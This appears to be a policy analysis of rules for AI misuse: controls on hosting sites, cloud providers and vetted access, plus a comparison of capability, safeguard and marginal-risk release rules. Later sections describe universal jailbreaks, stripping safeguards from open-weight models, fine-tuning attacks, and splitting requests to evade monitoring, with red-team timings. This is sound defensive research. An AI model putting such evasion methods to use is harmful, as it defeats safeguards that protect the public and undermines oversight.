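Rules based on capability, safeguards or marginal risk mainly govern a developer's decision to release a model. Supporters of a fourth approach think too much depends on that decision. Developers can't control published copies, so these supporters want to place duties on whoever still has control. That could be a site that distributes models, a cloud company that runs them, a laboratory supplier or, once someone has misused a model, a court.

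*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm through five stages. A developer builds a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use does some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Most policy for advanced AI acts on the first two stages, but doing so gets harder as training becomes cheaper. By one estimate, the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A rule that applies above a fixed level of capability would therefore cover more and more small developers, and perhaps one day individuals. Bernardi and colleagues want governments to act on the later stages as well as the first two.

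The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, is more sceptical of restricting models. It argues that such restrictions burden companies that build tools instead of the people who misuse them, and that they rely on a single chokepoint, which a breakthrough in cheap training could remove.

### Sites that distribute models

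People usually download open models from large sharing sites. Tse and colleagues see these sites, and the businesses that deploy downloaded models, as the main remaining places to check identities and monitor use. A rule could require sites to verify who uploads a model, remove models built for harm, and ask for identification before anyone downloads a particularly capable model.

A dispute over sexual images shows what such duties might involve. In a July 2026 letter (Joint Economic Committee, 2026), Senator Margaret Hassan asked Hugging Face how it reviews tools before they go public, how many it has removed and how victims can complain. She cited researchers who examined nearly 500 tools on the platform and found that only 3% showed signs of checking their output and none checked users' prompts or images. Hugging Face had reportedly said that it was technically unable to filter prompts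 or scan outputs across the platform, and Hassan asked why.

The right controls may depend on what a site offers. A filter could check requests to a tool that runs online but not to a downloaded model, so a duty to moderate requests makes sense only for online tools. Identity checks and removals could also apply to downloads.

A model removed from one site may reappear on another. 404 Media reported that when a sharing site banned models made to generate images of real people, under pressure from payment processors, users organised to copy them elsewhere. A rule would have to cover every large site to prevent this, and people could still share files privately. Sites also struggle to recognise altered copies, because restrictions on the original model often disappear when someone uploads a new version. Researchers are developing ways to identify which model a copy came from. Tse and colleagues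 think these would make anonymous misuse harder, although a determined person could defeat them.

### Cloud providers

Running or fine-tuning the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues think that mainly well-resourced attackers could misuse them. An attacker without suitable hardware would have to rent it. A rule could require cloud companies to keep records, act on reports of misuse and verify customers who rent more than a set amount of computing power. Banks already make similar "know your customer" checks to prevent money laundering.

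A cloud company that sells a model as a service handles the requests, so it could run a classifier on them. A company that only rents out machines knows who is paying and how much computing they use, but reading its customers' work would take away the privacy that leads many businesses to run their own models. For these companies, a duty to check identities is more practical than a duty to monitor content. Neither duty would affect attackers who own their hardware, use a smaller model or rent from a provider in a country without the rule.

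### Physical inputs, data and criminal law

Suppliers of synthetic DNA can make biological attacks harder by comparing each order with known dangerous sequences and checking that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Kapoor and Narayanan favour better screening of these orders, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and tests in which trusted experts look for gaps in the defences by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI. These measures work whichever AI model an attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses none.

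A screening rule would affect anyone who has to buy from a supplier it covers. It could miss an insider at an approved laboratory, or someone who buys abroad. If screening were voluntary, an attacker could choose a supplier that didn't screen. Screening physical goods also does not protect against cyber attacks.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* proposes protecting specialised data too. The data needed to fine-tune a model for a dangerous task may be harder to get than the model itself. Institutions that hold such data could restrict it to approved researchers. Such limits would not help if the model had already learned the material or the data had leaked.

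Criminal law applies to the person who causes the harm. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that governments may need to criminalise some harmful uses of AI, partly because the threat of punishment can deter people. Kapoor and Narayanan describe how, after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. A similar law for AI might punish someone who supplied an altered model to help an attacker, but not a researcher who published one to study it.

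Such a law would do little to deter attackers who expect to die, work for a hostile government or think nobody can identify them. If someone runs a model at home, there may be no company records to use as evidence. It is also an open question, according to Tse and colleagues, who is responsible when several people have contributed to an altered model.

### Different access for different users

Attackers and defenders often make the same requests, so vetted access relies on checking who is asking instead of making a single release decision for everyone. The two largest programmes for cyber defenders are voluntary, and the companies choose who gets in, but a regulator could require identity checks for particular capabilities.

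Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 with about 50 partners, who used Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5, to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company then added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare companies. It estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

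OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber relies more on applications. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the programme began in February with automated identity checks and that OpenAI later added more levels. By November 2026 it was called Daybreak and had two tiers, Blue and Red.

| | Project Glasswing | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Organisations with critical software that meet Anthropic's security requirements | Organisations that pass a review; individuals can apply only for Blue and need to be 18, verify their identity, and have a paid account and a physical security key |
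| What it unlocks | Mythos Preview, and later Mythos 5 | Blue: fewer refusals from several general models. Red: specialised cyber models, and fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra |
| Permitted work | Defensive work on partners' own software and open-source software | Authorised security work on systems the user owns or has permission to test; no access for outside customers |
| Continuing checks | Security controls at partner organisations; Anthropic's announcements give few details of monitoring | Usage rules and remaining safeguards still apply; approval doesn't automatically exempt users from data retention |

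Daybreak covers more kinds of user but gives most of them less access. A Blue user still gets Astra with its ordinary safeguards, and even a Red organisation needs separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, the most restricted of the specialised models. OpenAI turns the extra access off by default, so an organisation has to enable it for particular staff or projects. Security teams can also apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes some safeguards on the company's less powerful models for approved teams.

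Since August 2026, Anthropic has also let some customers use Mythos 5 without letting them prompt it. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), they submit their code to a scanning product and get back a list of flaws with suggested fixes. A person must approve each fix. Customers cannot ask the model to write an attack, but a list of unpatched flaws could still help someone who submitted another organisation's code. Anthropic says the product is for code the customer owns, but ownership is hard to establish for open-source software that anyone can copy.

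Vetted users can also lose access if permission is withdrawn. The US government suspended access to Mythos 5 in June 2026, then restored it to approved organisations. Defenders who held an open model could have kept using it, as could attackers.

### What to do with the extra time

Restrictions on the best models give defenders time before attackers get something similar. Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed indefinitely preventing dangerous models from spreading. She thinks that would become increasingly invasive, because a task that first requires a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

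Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by temporarily delaying wide release and by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. A delay prevents some misuse while it lasts, but if nobody improves their defences during it, society is just as exposed when it ends. Suppose open models will gain a capability in 8 months, and the relevant defence will take 36 months to build if work starts now. Attackers would have the capability for 28 months before the defence was ready. Delaying release by another six months would cut this to 22 months.

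Bernardi and colleagues divide the work into avoidance, defence and remedy. If criminals use AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff, the company can make contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff and install tools that flag suspicious messages (defence), and limit what a successful intruder can do with stolen documents (remedy). For an attack on a power grid, remedies include backup power for hospitals and rehearsed plans for restoring supply.

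Project Glasswing shows both the value of early access and how much work remains. Anthropic reported in June that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but did not say how many they had fixed. It described checking, reporting and patching the flaws as the new bottleneck. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Glasswing had about 200 partners, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the best defensive tools. In August it added a $35 million fund for open-source security, but the fund is paid out in Claude credits, and volunteers still need time to review the fixes.

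Voluntary programmes are unlikely to reach every school, hospital and small public agency with weak defences. The Centre for Future Generations would require operators of critical infrastructure to have their AI security assessed, and would subsidise approved tools for them. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments often struggle to strengthen defences, because the work needs money and cooperation among many agencies, while a single order can restrict a company. This helps explain why governments may choose restrictions even when better defences would last longer.

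### Private computers, excluded researchers and slow defences

Critics point out that hosting rules can't control a model on someone's own computer. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that capable local models have removed the chance to detect misuse or enforce safeguards in work on weapons of mass destruction. Supporters can reply that an attacker with a private model may still have to buy materials, get into a protected network or avoid arrest. That is a good argument for screening and stronger security, but a weaker one for cloud checks, which will catch fewer people as capable models get smaller.

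Identity checks can also exclude people with good reasons to use a less restricted model. An independent security researcher can't apply for Daybreak's Red tier, and Glasswing selects organisations. In WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, the developer of a tool for removing refusals argues that giving unrestricted models only to the powerful would entrench their power. The article also describes legitimate uses for unrestricted models, such as police simulations of terrorist attacks.

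Supporters can answer that vetted access excludes fewer people than a complete refusal, and that less dangerous models can stay open to everyone. But a company has little reason to spend money vetting an unknown applicant who might embarrass it. A rule that made vetting compulsory should also require published criteria, a way to appeal and a route for people without a large employer, perhaps through a university or a supervised research environment.

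The slow pace of biological defences is a harder objection to answer. The defences Toner suggests building include a universal flu vaccine, drugs that work against many viruses, and better disease monitoring. She thought the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens, and she accepts that it may be too short to prevent serious attacks. Some measures, such as stockpiling protective equipment and screening DNA orders, are faster because they don't need a scientific breakthrough. While they build the slower defences, governments would need to restrict the most dangerous models for longer or accept more risk. In biology, controls on hosting and use therefore work better alongside a capability limit than in place of one.

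## Where the rules give different answers

A regulator can combine controls on hosting and use with any release rule, so adopting those controls still leaves it to choose among a capability rule, a safeguard rule and a marginal-risk rule. The choice makes little difference for most models. The rules give different answers for models that would be dangerous without their safeguards, and how those answers differ depends on whether the developer publishes the weights.

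### Four cases

Suppose a regulator sets a danger threshold, the level of capability at which a model without safeguards could give serious help with a biological or cyber attack. Each rule would treat models above and below this threshold as follows.

| Case | Capability rule | Safeguard rule | Marginal-risk rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, below the threshold | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Open weights, below the threshold | Allow | Allow | Allow, unless the release adds a lot to what attackers already have |
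| Hosted, above the threshold | Strict version: vetted users only. Looser version: allow up to a second, higher limit | Allow if the safeguards withstand the stated attack | Allow, unless someone shows that attackers would gain something new despite the safeguards |
| Open weights, above the threshold | Block | Block, unless the safeguards survive tampering | Block only if someone shows a substantial added risk |

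*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* found that even the version of gpt-oss-120b fine-tuned for harm stayed below OpenAI's High level. By that result, the model belongs in the second row, and all three rules would probably have let OpenAI publish it.

A capability rule and a marginal-risk rule can still lead to different decisions about a model below the capability threshold if the model is far ahead of its rivals. Suppose the threshold is a 30% success rate among beginners at a dangerous task, and beginners succeed 10% of the time with existing tools and 25% with a new open model. The capability rule allows the release, but a marginal-risk rule that tolerates increases of up to 5 percentage points blocks it once somebody has demonstrated the 15-point increase.

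If the threshold is lower for open-weight models, as Tse and colleagues recommend, how a model is released can also change which row it falls in.

### Why two of the rules merge for open weights

In the risk model of Clymer and colleagues, set out earlier, safeguards reduce risk by adding E(r), the extra days an attacker needs to get *r* requests answered. They built the model for hosted assistants, where an attacker may have to keep looking for new ways past the safeguards. Someone who holds the weights removes the refusals once, and every later request costs nothing extra. Someone who downloads a copy that another person has already stripped spends almost no time at all. With E(r) close to zero,

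p_safeguarded(r/Q) ≈ p_unsafeguarded(r/Q)

and the expected damage is the same as for a model that refuses nothing. If both rules use the same limit on damage, they now give the same answer.

The rules give different answers again only if tamper resistance works, and the standard for that is high. A company that hosts a model can reasonably test its safeguards against novices, because it can ban a skilled attacker or patch the method they used. Safeguards in a published model have to withstand the most capable person who is willing to share the result. Tse and colleagues describe research that aims to make removing a safeguard cost nearly as much as retraining the model. An attacker would then gain little by starting from the published copy.

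Weaker safeguards are still worth having. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove them. In his model of release policies, Commey assumes that removable safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the benefit defenders get from the AI model by 13%. Under these assumptions, open release with safeguards does much better than open release with minimal restrictions. A regulator could therefore require default safeguards on every open model without accepting them as a reason to permit a dangerous one.

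### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Each year 200 people want a model's help with an attack, and their exposure to the model is

exposure = attackers × share who get through × days of access

If the developer hosts the model, 2% get past the safeguards, and the developer cuts each of them off after 3 days. If the developer publishes the weights, 95% can remove the safeguards or find a copy without them, and they can use it all year.

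- Hosted: 200 × 0.02 × 3 = 12 attacker-days
- Open weights: 200 × 0.95 × 365 = 69,350 attacker-days

If existing open models already supply 80% of the uplift, a marginal-risk rule counts only the remaining 20% of the open model's exposure, or 13,870 attacker-days.

The regulator also needs a limit to compare these figures with. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* makes this a condition of any marginal-risk analysis. If the limit is 5,000 attacker-days a year under both the safeguard rule and the marginal-risk rule, the hosted model easily passes both and the open model fails both. The open release would pass the marginal-risk rule only if existing models supplied about 93% of the uplift, instead of 80%. The capability rule blocks the open release whatever the sum is, because the model is above the threshold. The strict version of that rule also limits the hosted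 model to vetted users.

A share as low as 2% is more plausible when an attack requires many answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a study of classifiers that guard against universal jailbreaks, assumed a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a harmful task, based on its best red-teamer's results. For a task with eight steps, the chance of getting all eight answers is 0.6⁸, or about 1.7%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but they aren't once an attacker has a universal jailbreak.

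The following changes start from the original figures each time.

| Change | New exposure, in attacker-days | Verdict that changes |
|---|---|---|
| A universal jailbreak goes unnoticed for 120 days, but only the original 2% have it | Hosted: 480 | None |
| The same jailbreak spreads to 95% of attackers | Hosted: 22,800 | The safeguard rule blocks the hosted model |
| An equally capable open model from a rival arrives after 120 days | Added by the open release: 4,560 | The marginal-risk rule allows the open release |
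| Only 2% can strip the open model, and they keep their copies private | Open: 1,460, of which added: 292 | The safeguard rule and the marginal-risk rule both allow the open release |

The number of people who have a jailbreak matters more here than how long it lasts. Four people who kept a jailbreak secret for a year would account for 1,460 attacker-days, which is below the limit. If 190 people had it, they would pass the limit after 26 days, so the company would have to find and fix it within that time.

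Selling fine-tuning could also raise the hosted share. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used fine-tuning to remove safeguards from both the hosted model GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open model Llama 2. It concludes that restricting open weights prevents only one form of the same attack. That is true, but a company that hosts a model still controls the altered copy. If half of the attackers succeeded by fine-tuning and each lost access after 3 days, the exposure would be 300.

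The rival changes the result under the marginal-risk rule only if it would publish whatever the regulator decided. The safeguard rule blocks the open model with or without the rival. In a simplified version of Commey's model, faster access to substitutes always strengthens the case for broad release over controlled access. But however fast that access is, it may not justify broad release if opportunistic misuse is severe or the irreversible losses are large.

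Strong tamper resistance is the least stable of these changes, because it depends on four people keeping their copies private. If one of them shared a stripped copy on the first day, the exposure would return to 69,350. If someone shared a copy later, the safeguards would have to have held for about 339 days to keep the first year's exposure below 5,000, and the second year would then count in full.

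None of these changes affects the capability rule, which makes it predictable. For the same reason, Commey calls a capability threshold "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule".

### What the sum leaves out

The example assumes that all 200 attackers are identical and start on the day of release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A year with a stripped model is worth far less to someone with no laboratory or suitable hardware than to a funded team. The number of attackers may not stay fixed either. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimated the risk in nine attack scenarios and found that AI raised it in seven. The number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success and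 the damage per attack all contributed, and none was consistently the most important. The paper advises against basing decisions on its exact figures.

The sum also ignores severity, counting a day of help with phishing the same as a day of help with a pathogen. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate for 2028 was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That increase amounts to at least 950 expected deaths a year. The estimate fell back to 0.4% if leading models also had to have closed weights and protection against jailbreaks, and DNA suppliers had to screen orders and customers. The experts judged these measures as a package, so their answers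 can't be used to estimate the effect of closed weights alone.

When the possible damage is large enough, even a well-guarded hosted model can fail. Anterola and colleagues estimated the added cyber harm from a model about as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, starting from a global cybercrime cost of roughly $500 billion a year. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public programming interface provides. They present the figure as a target for auditors to check, and it depends on their illustrative assumptions.

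The sum also leaves out benefits, which depend partly on who gets the model first. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model a race between an attacker and a defender over the same software flaws. After finding a flaw, the attacker has to write code to exploit it, while the defender has to write, test and release a patch and then wait for users to install it. In the game, giving both sides the same AI model at the same time doesn't help the defender and can leave it worse off, but giving it to the defender first creates a useful lead. Mozilla, for example, used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before any public release of the model. The game's estimates of AI capability come from a panel of language models, so its ranking of the options is more informative than its exact results.

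This weakens a common argument for open release, that publication helps defenders as much as attackers. But an early-access programme may leave out many of the defenders who need help. In Commey's main scenario, giving selected defenders early access before open release scores only slightly better than immediate open release with safeguards.

### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. One person might want a limit of 500 attacker-days and another 50,000. They might also disagree about what to do when a figure is missing. A marginal-risk rule lets the developer publish in that case, while a safeguard rule makes the developer wait until it has evidence.

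Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated attackers need to find a substitute and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection. Controlled access was the best policy in 7.7% of cases when he tested narrow ranges of assumptions, and in 32.3% when he tested wide ones.

Four factual questions would do most to decide between the positions, and each corresponds to part of the worked example:

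1. **How long do safeguards on hosted models hold?** This determines the 2% and the 3 days. If companies usually find and fix serious jailbreaks before they spread, a safeguard rule can work for hosted models. If jailbreaks spread widely and go unnoticed for months, there is a stronger case for applying a strict capability limit to hosted models as well.
2. **Do safeguards survive publication?** This determines the 95%. As long as a skilled person can strip a model and share it, the safeguard rule and the capability rule agree on open weights, and a regulator gains nothing by choosing between them there.
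3. **How much does a release add?** This determines the 80% that existing models supply. The closer it is to 100%, the less a regulator achieves by blocking one more open model. If a model is the first to offer a dangerous capability, the figure is close to zero, and a marginal-risk rule blocks the release too, provided someone can show the added risk in time.
4. **Does the rule reach foreign models?** This determines whether the rival's arrival after 120 days matters. If the rival is beyond the regulator's reach, blocking the domestic model prevents at most 22,800 of the 69,350 attacker-days, or about a third. If the rule covers both developers, blocking both models prevents the full amount.

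## How long safeguards on hosted models hold

The worked example assumed that 2% of attackers get past a hosted model's safeguards and that the company cuts each of them off after three days. Companies and government institutes rarely publish either figure, but they do publish how long skilled testers need to break in. For the best-defended systems, that time has risen from minutes to hours, and in a few tests to several days of work.

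### Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers*, a January 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, describes a way to build classifiers that guard a model against universal jailbreaks. The researchers start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. The one for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes example requests and answers for both categories, and the researchers train two classifiers on them. One checks the user's request. The other scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples.

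Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. When graders required about as much detail as the unguarded model would give, nobody got more than six. One report initially looked like a success because a software error let some text through after the prototype's classifier had flagged it.

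The 3,000-hour result comes from a prototype that refused far more requests than later versions did. Anthropic then trained a more practical version to block information about chemical weapons and tested it with automated attacks. This version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on Claude's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

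Testers later broke Anthropic's implementation of the 2025 design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports four jailbreaks that each got the model to answer all eight questions in a new test with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The testers reported that these took 27 hours to find on average. Anthropic built three successors and tested each similarly. It classed an attack as a high-risk flaw if the attack drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions.

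| Version | Attempts by testers | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty programme, but outside experts found some | 27.8 | 0.036% |
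| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | None | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final version saves money with a probe, a small calculation that checks the model's internal activity for signs of harmful content. The probe passes only about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. Anthropic ran the system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic for a month from 1 December 2025, and it flagged one request in 2,000. Some of those requests were presumably harmful, so the false alarm rate would have been lower. Testers spent about 1,736 hours attacking this version and found their only high-risk flaw after 30 hours.

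The evidence that the final version needs less computation is much stronger than the evidence that it is harder to break. If it had been no stronger than the 2025 design, testers would have found an average of three or four high-risk flaws in 198,000 attempts. They would still have found one or none about 12% of the time, assuming each attempt had the same independent chance of success. Anthropic also changed the questions and payments partway through the series, which makes the versions harder to compare.

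Bounty programmes can miss jailbreaks too. Participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but experts working outside the programme found one, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The final version could also have a universal jailbreak that participants missed.

### The UK institute's attack times

Anthropic designed and reported those tests itself. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is more independent and draws on tests of several companies' systems. The institute found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards it tested. With these jailbreaks, its testers got prohibited information that was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model would give without safeguards.

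The institute compared how long its experts took to break the safeguards of two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. They broke the older system in 10 minutes with a method that was already public. For the newer system they had to invent a method, which took over seven hours. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

That is a fortyfold increase, but it comes from comparing only two systems in one of the most heavily defended fields. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, described much more uneven progress in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). His team needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse and about 10 minutes to break its safeguards against other harms. Among the latest models from different developers, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. The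 institute also found that some systems answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

More capable models don't necessarily have better safeguards. The institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack and found that capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. It attributes improvements in resistance mainly to the money and effort companies put into their defences. A regulator therefore can't infer that a model is hard to misuse because it is capable. Strong safeguards against biological misuse also aren't evidence that a model will resist being used for cyber attacks.

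The Decoder reports that the institute's testers later developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had identified for the test, including tasks in which the model acts over several steps. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which carries New York Times reporting, probably describes the same test, as it also gives about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot.

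Six hours is slightly less than the seven hours for the earlier system, but this doesn't show that safeguards got worse, because the six-hour test covered cyber security and the seven-hour test covered biology. In Davies's example, safeguards outside biology held for only 10 minutes, so six hours may be an improvement for cyber security. Measuring a trend would require the same testers to attack successive models with the same set of requests.

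### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

Weak safeguards would be especially harmful on OpenAI's Astra, which has a Critical cyber rating. *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests like these can exaggerate progress. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to break earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. To check whether the improvement carried over to new attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking system that it had not used in training.

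A refusal rate also doesn't tell a regulator how long safeguards hold, because attackers can keep trying. Suppose each attempt independently has an 8.5% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − 0.915ⁿ

which is 59% after ten attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and Astra's classifiers might stop an answer that the model itself failed to refuse. OpenAI therefore also tests whether a model can withstand every one of a series of attacks by an opponent that adapts to its answers. Astra did better on this test than earlier models.

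Four private red-teaming organisations attacked the model with its safeguards running. OpenAI gave them more information than an ordinary user would have, such as which safeguard had blocked an attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required more than a mild gain in prohibited help and evidence that the model still worked well.

OpenAI's automated searches did better at breaking its own system. They found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop cyber exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them before release. The searches had access to the model's private reasoning and to internal safeguard policies, so the same jailbreaks would have been harder for an outsider to find. One measured part of the work used about 200,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, and OpenAI reported more than 700,000 for GPT-5.6. These figures measure OpenAI's search effort,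 but they don't show how soon it found the first jailbreak.

SecureBio, which co-wrote the testing standard described earlier, gave Astra a set of biology requests without trying to jailbreak it. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%.

Astra still answered about a sixth of the requests that SecureBio wanted it to refuse, which shows why testers should try plain requests before looking for elaborate jailbreaks. The figure doesn't directly measure dangerous help, because such answers can vary a lot in risk, as SecureBio noted in its earlier assessment of Sol.

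### When customers can retrain the model

The attack times above are for people who could only send prompts. The UK AI Security Institute warns that access to hosted fine-tuning may create vulnerabilities that are hard to mitigate, but it gives no times for fine-tuning attacks. The earlier GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment is poor evidence about current services, because that model came out before the classifiers described here.

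A provider can screen a customer's training examples for harmful text, but ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals even when every example is harmless. A filter that correctly accepts each example would miss their combined effect, which an attacker could try to produce on purpose. A much stricter filter would also reject data from honest customers, such as a hospital whose notes mention poisonings and overdoses.

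Testing the altered copy is more direct. A provider could send the model the same harmful requests before and after training, and decline to host the altered copy if it had started to answer them. But a copy could refuse the test requests and still answer other harmful ones, so the provider would also need to monitor it in use.

The company can keep using its classifiers after a model is fine-tuned, but some of the newest ones may become less accurate. Anthropic's probe and OpenAI's activation classifiers both use a model's internal activity as input, and OpenAI trains its classifiers separately for each model because activity patterns differ. Fine-tuning changes the weights and could change those patterns too. A classifier that uses only the text would avoid this particular problem. This is another reason to assess each form of deployment separately, as the GovAI report recommends.

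### What happens after a breach

Getting past the safeguards once may not be enough to cause harms that require a lot of help. OpenAI expects someone who wants to misuse Astra for a biological attack to need repeated, tailored advice at many stages. Each request gives the company another chance to notice. If monitoring caught one harmful request in ten, an attacker who made 30 requests would have a 96% chance of being caught at least once. This assumes that each request has an independent chance of being caught, but a jailbreak that hides one request from the monitor may well hide the others.

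Cyber misuse can be harder to recognise, because a user can split an attack into steps that each look acceptable and spread them over several sessions or accounts. OpenAI says it therefore assesses whole operations as well as single requests. When an account looks risky, the company can watch it more closely, make the model more cautious with that user, restrict the account's access or ban it. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can tag each request with an identifier for the user who made it, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

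Banning an attacker doesn't stop others from using the same jailbreak, so the company also has to fix the weakness. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, adds defences and tests again. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, US government testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take control of a user's session under certain conditions. OpenAI fixed both within one business day, but they were partly conventional software flaws, and a universal jailbreak may take longer to fix. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the UK institute broke them, and The Decoder reports that the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

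A simple calculation shows how much detection and repair matter. Suppose an attacker looks for a jailbreak, uses it until the company fixes it, and then looks for another. The share of time during which the attacker has a working jailbreak is

(d + r) / (s + d + r)

where *s* is the time needed to find a jailbreak, *d* the time the company takes to detect it and *r* the time it takes to repair it. The figures below are invented.

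| Search | Detection | Repair | Share of time with a working jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 13 days | 1 day | 93% |
| 7 days | 13 days | 1 day | 67% |
| 1 day | 1 day | 1 day | 67% |
| 7 days | 1 day | 1 day | 22% |

In this example, cutting detection time from 13 days to one helps as much as making the jailbreak seven times harder to find. Yet most published tests measure only how hard a jailbreak is to find. If attackers share jailbreaks, the search time falls towards zero for everyone but the first to find one, and protection depends almost entirely on how fast the company responds.

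### What a rule would have to measure

A regulator would first have to define a breach. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Anthropic rejected one claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 because it judged that the answers gave no meaningful help with serious harm. Without a definition agreed in advance, a company and its critics can look at the same answers and disagree about whether the safeguards failed.

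In 2026 Anthropic proposed a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. Assessors score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack
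- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

The scores add up to a minimum level. Assessors can raise it, for instance if the company has no quick way to fix the problem, but they can't lower it. If a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, it gets a 0 whatever its other scores.

Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021 would have scored highly, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The scale therefore includes a judgement of marginal risk, so it has the moving-baseline problem described earlier.

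Anthropic's scale describes one jailbreak at a time. To judge a whole product, a regulator would need several other measurements.

| Measure | What to record | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Time to breach | Expert hours and computing used before the first universal jailbreak, and what the testers knew beforehand | The result depends on who the testers are |
| Breadth | Share of a fixed set of harmful requests that one method unlocks, in each field | A company may defend the tested requests best |
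| Quality of answers | Usefulness compared with the answers of the unguarded model | Requires access to a version without safeguards |
| Time to detection | Delay between the start of misuse and the company noticing | A company can't count misuse that it never notices |
| Time to repair | Delay until an independent tester confirms that the jailbreak and close variants no longer work | Testers need continued access |
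| False alarms | Share of harmless requests blocked, overall and in the affected field | Experts disagree about what is harmless |

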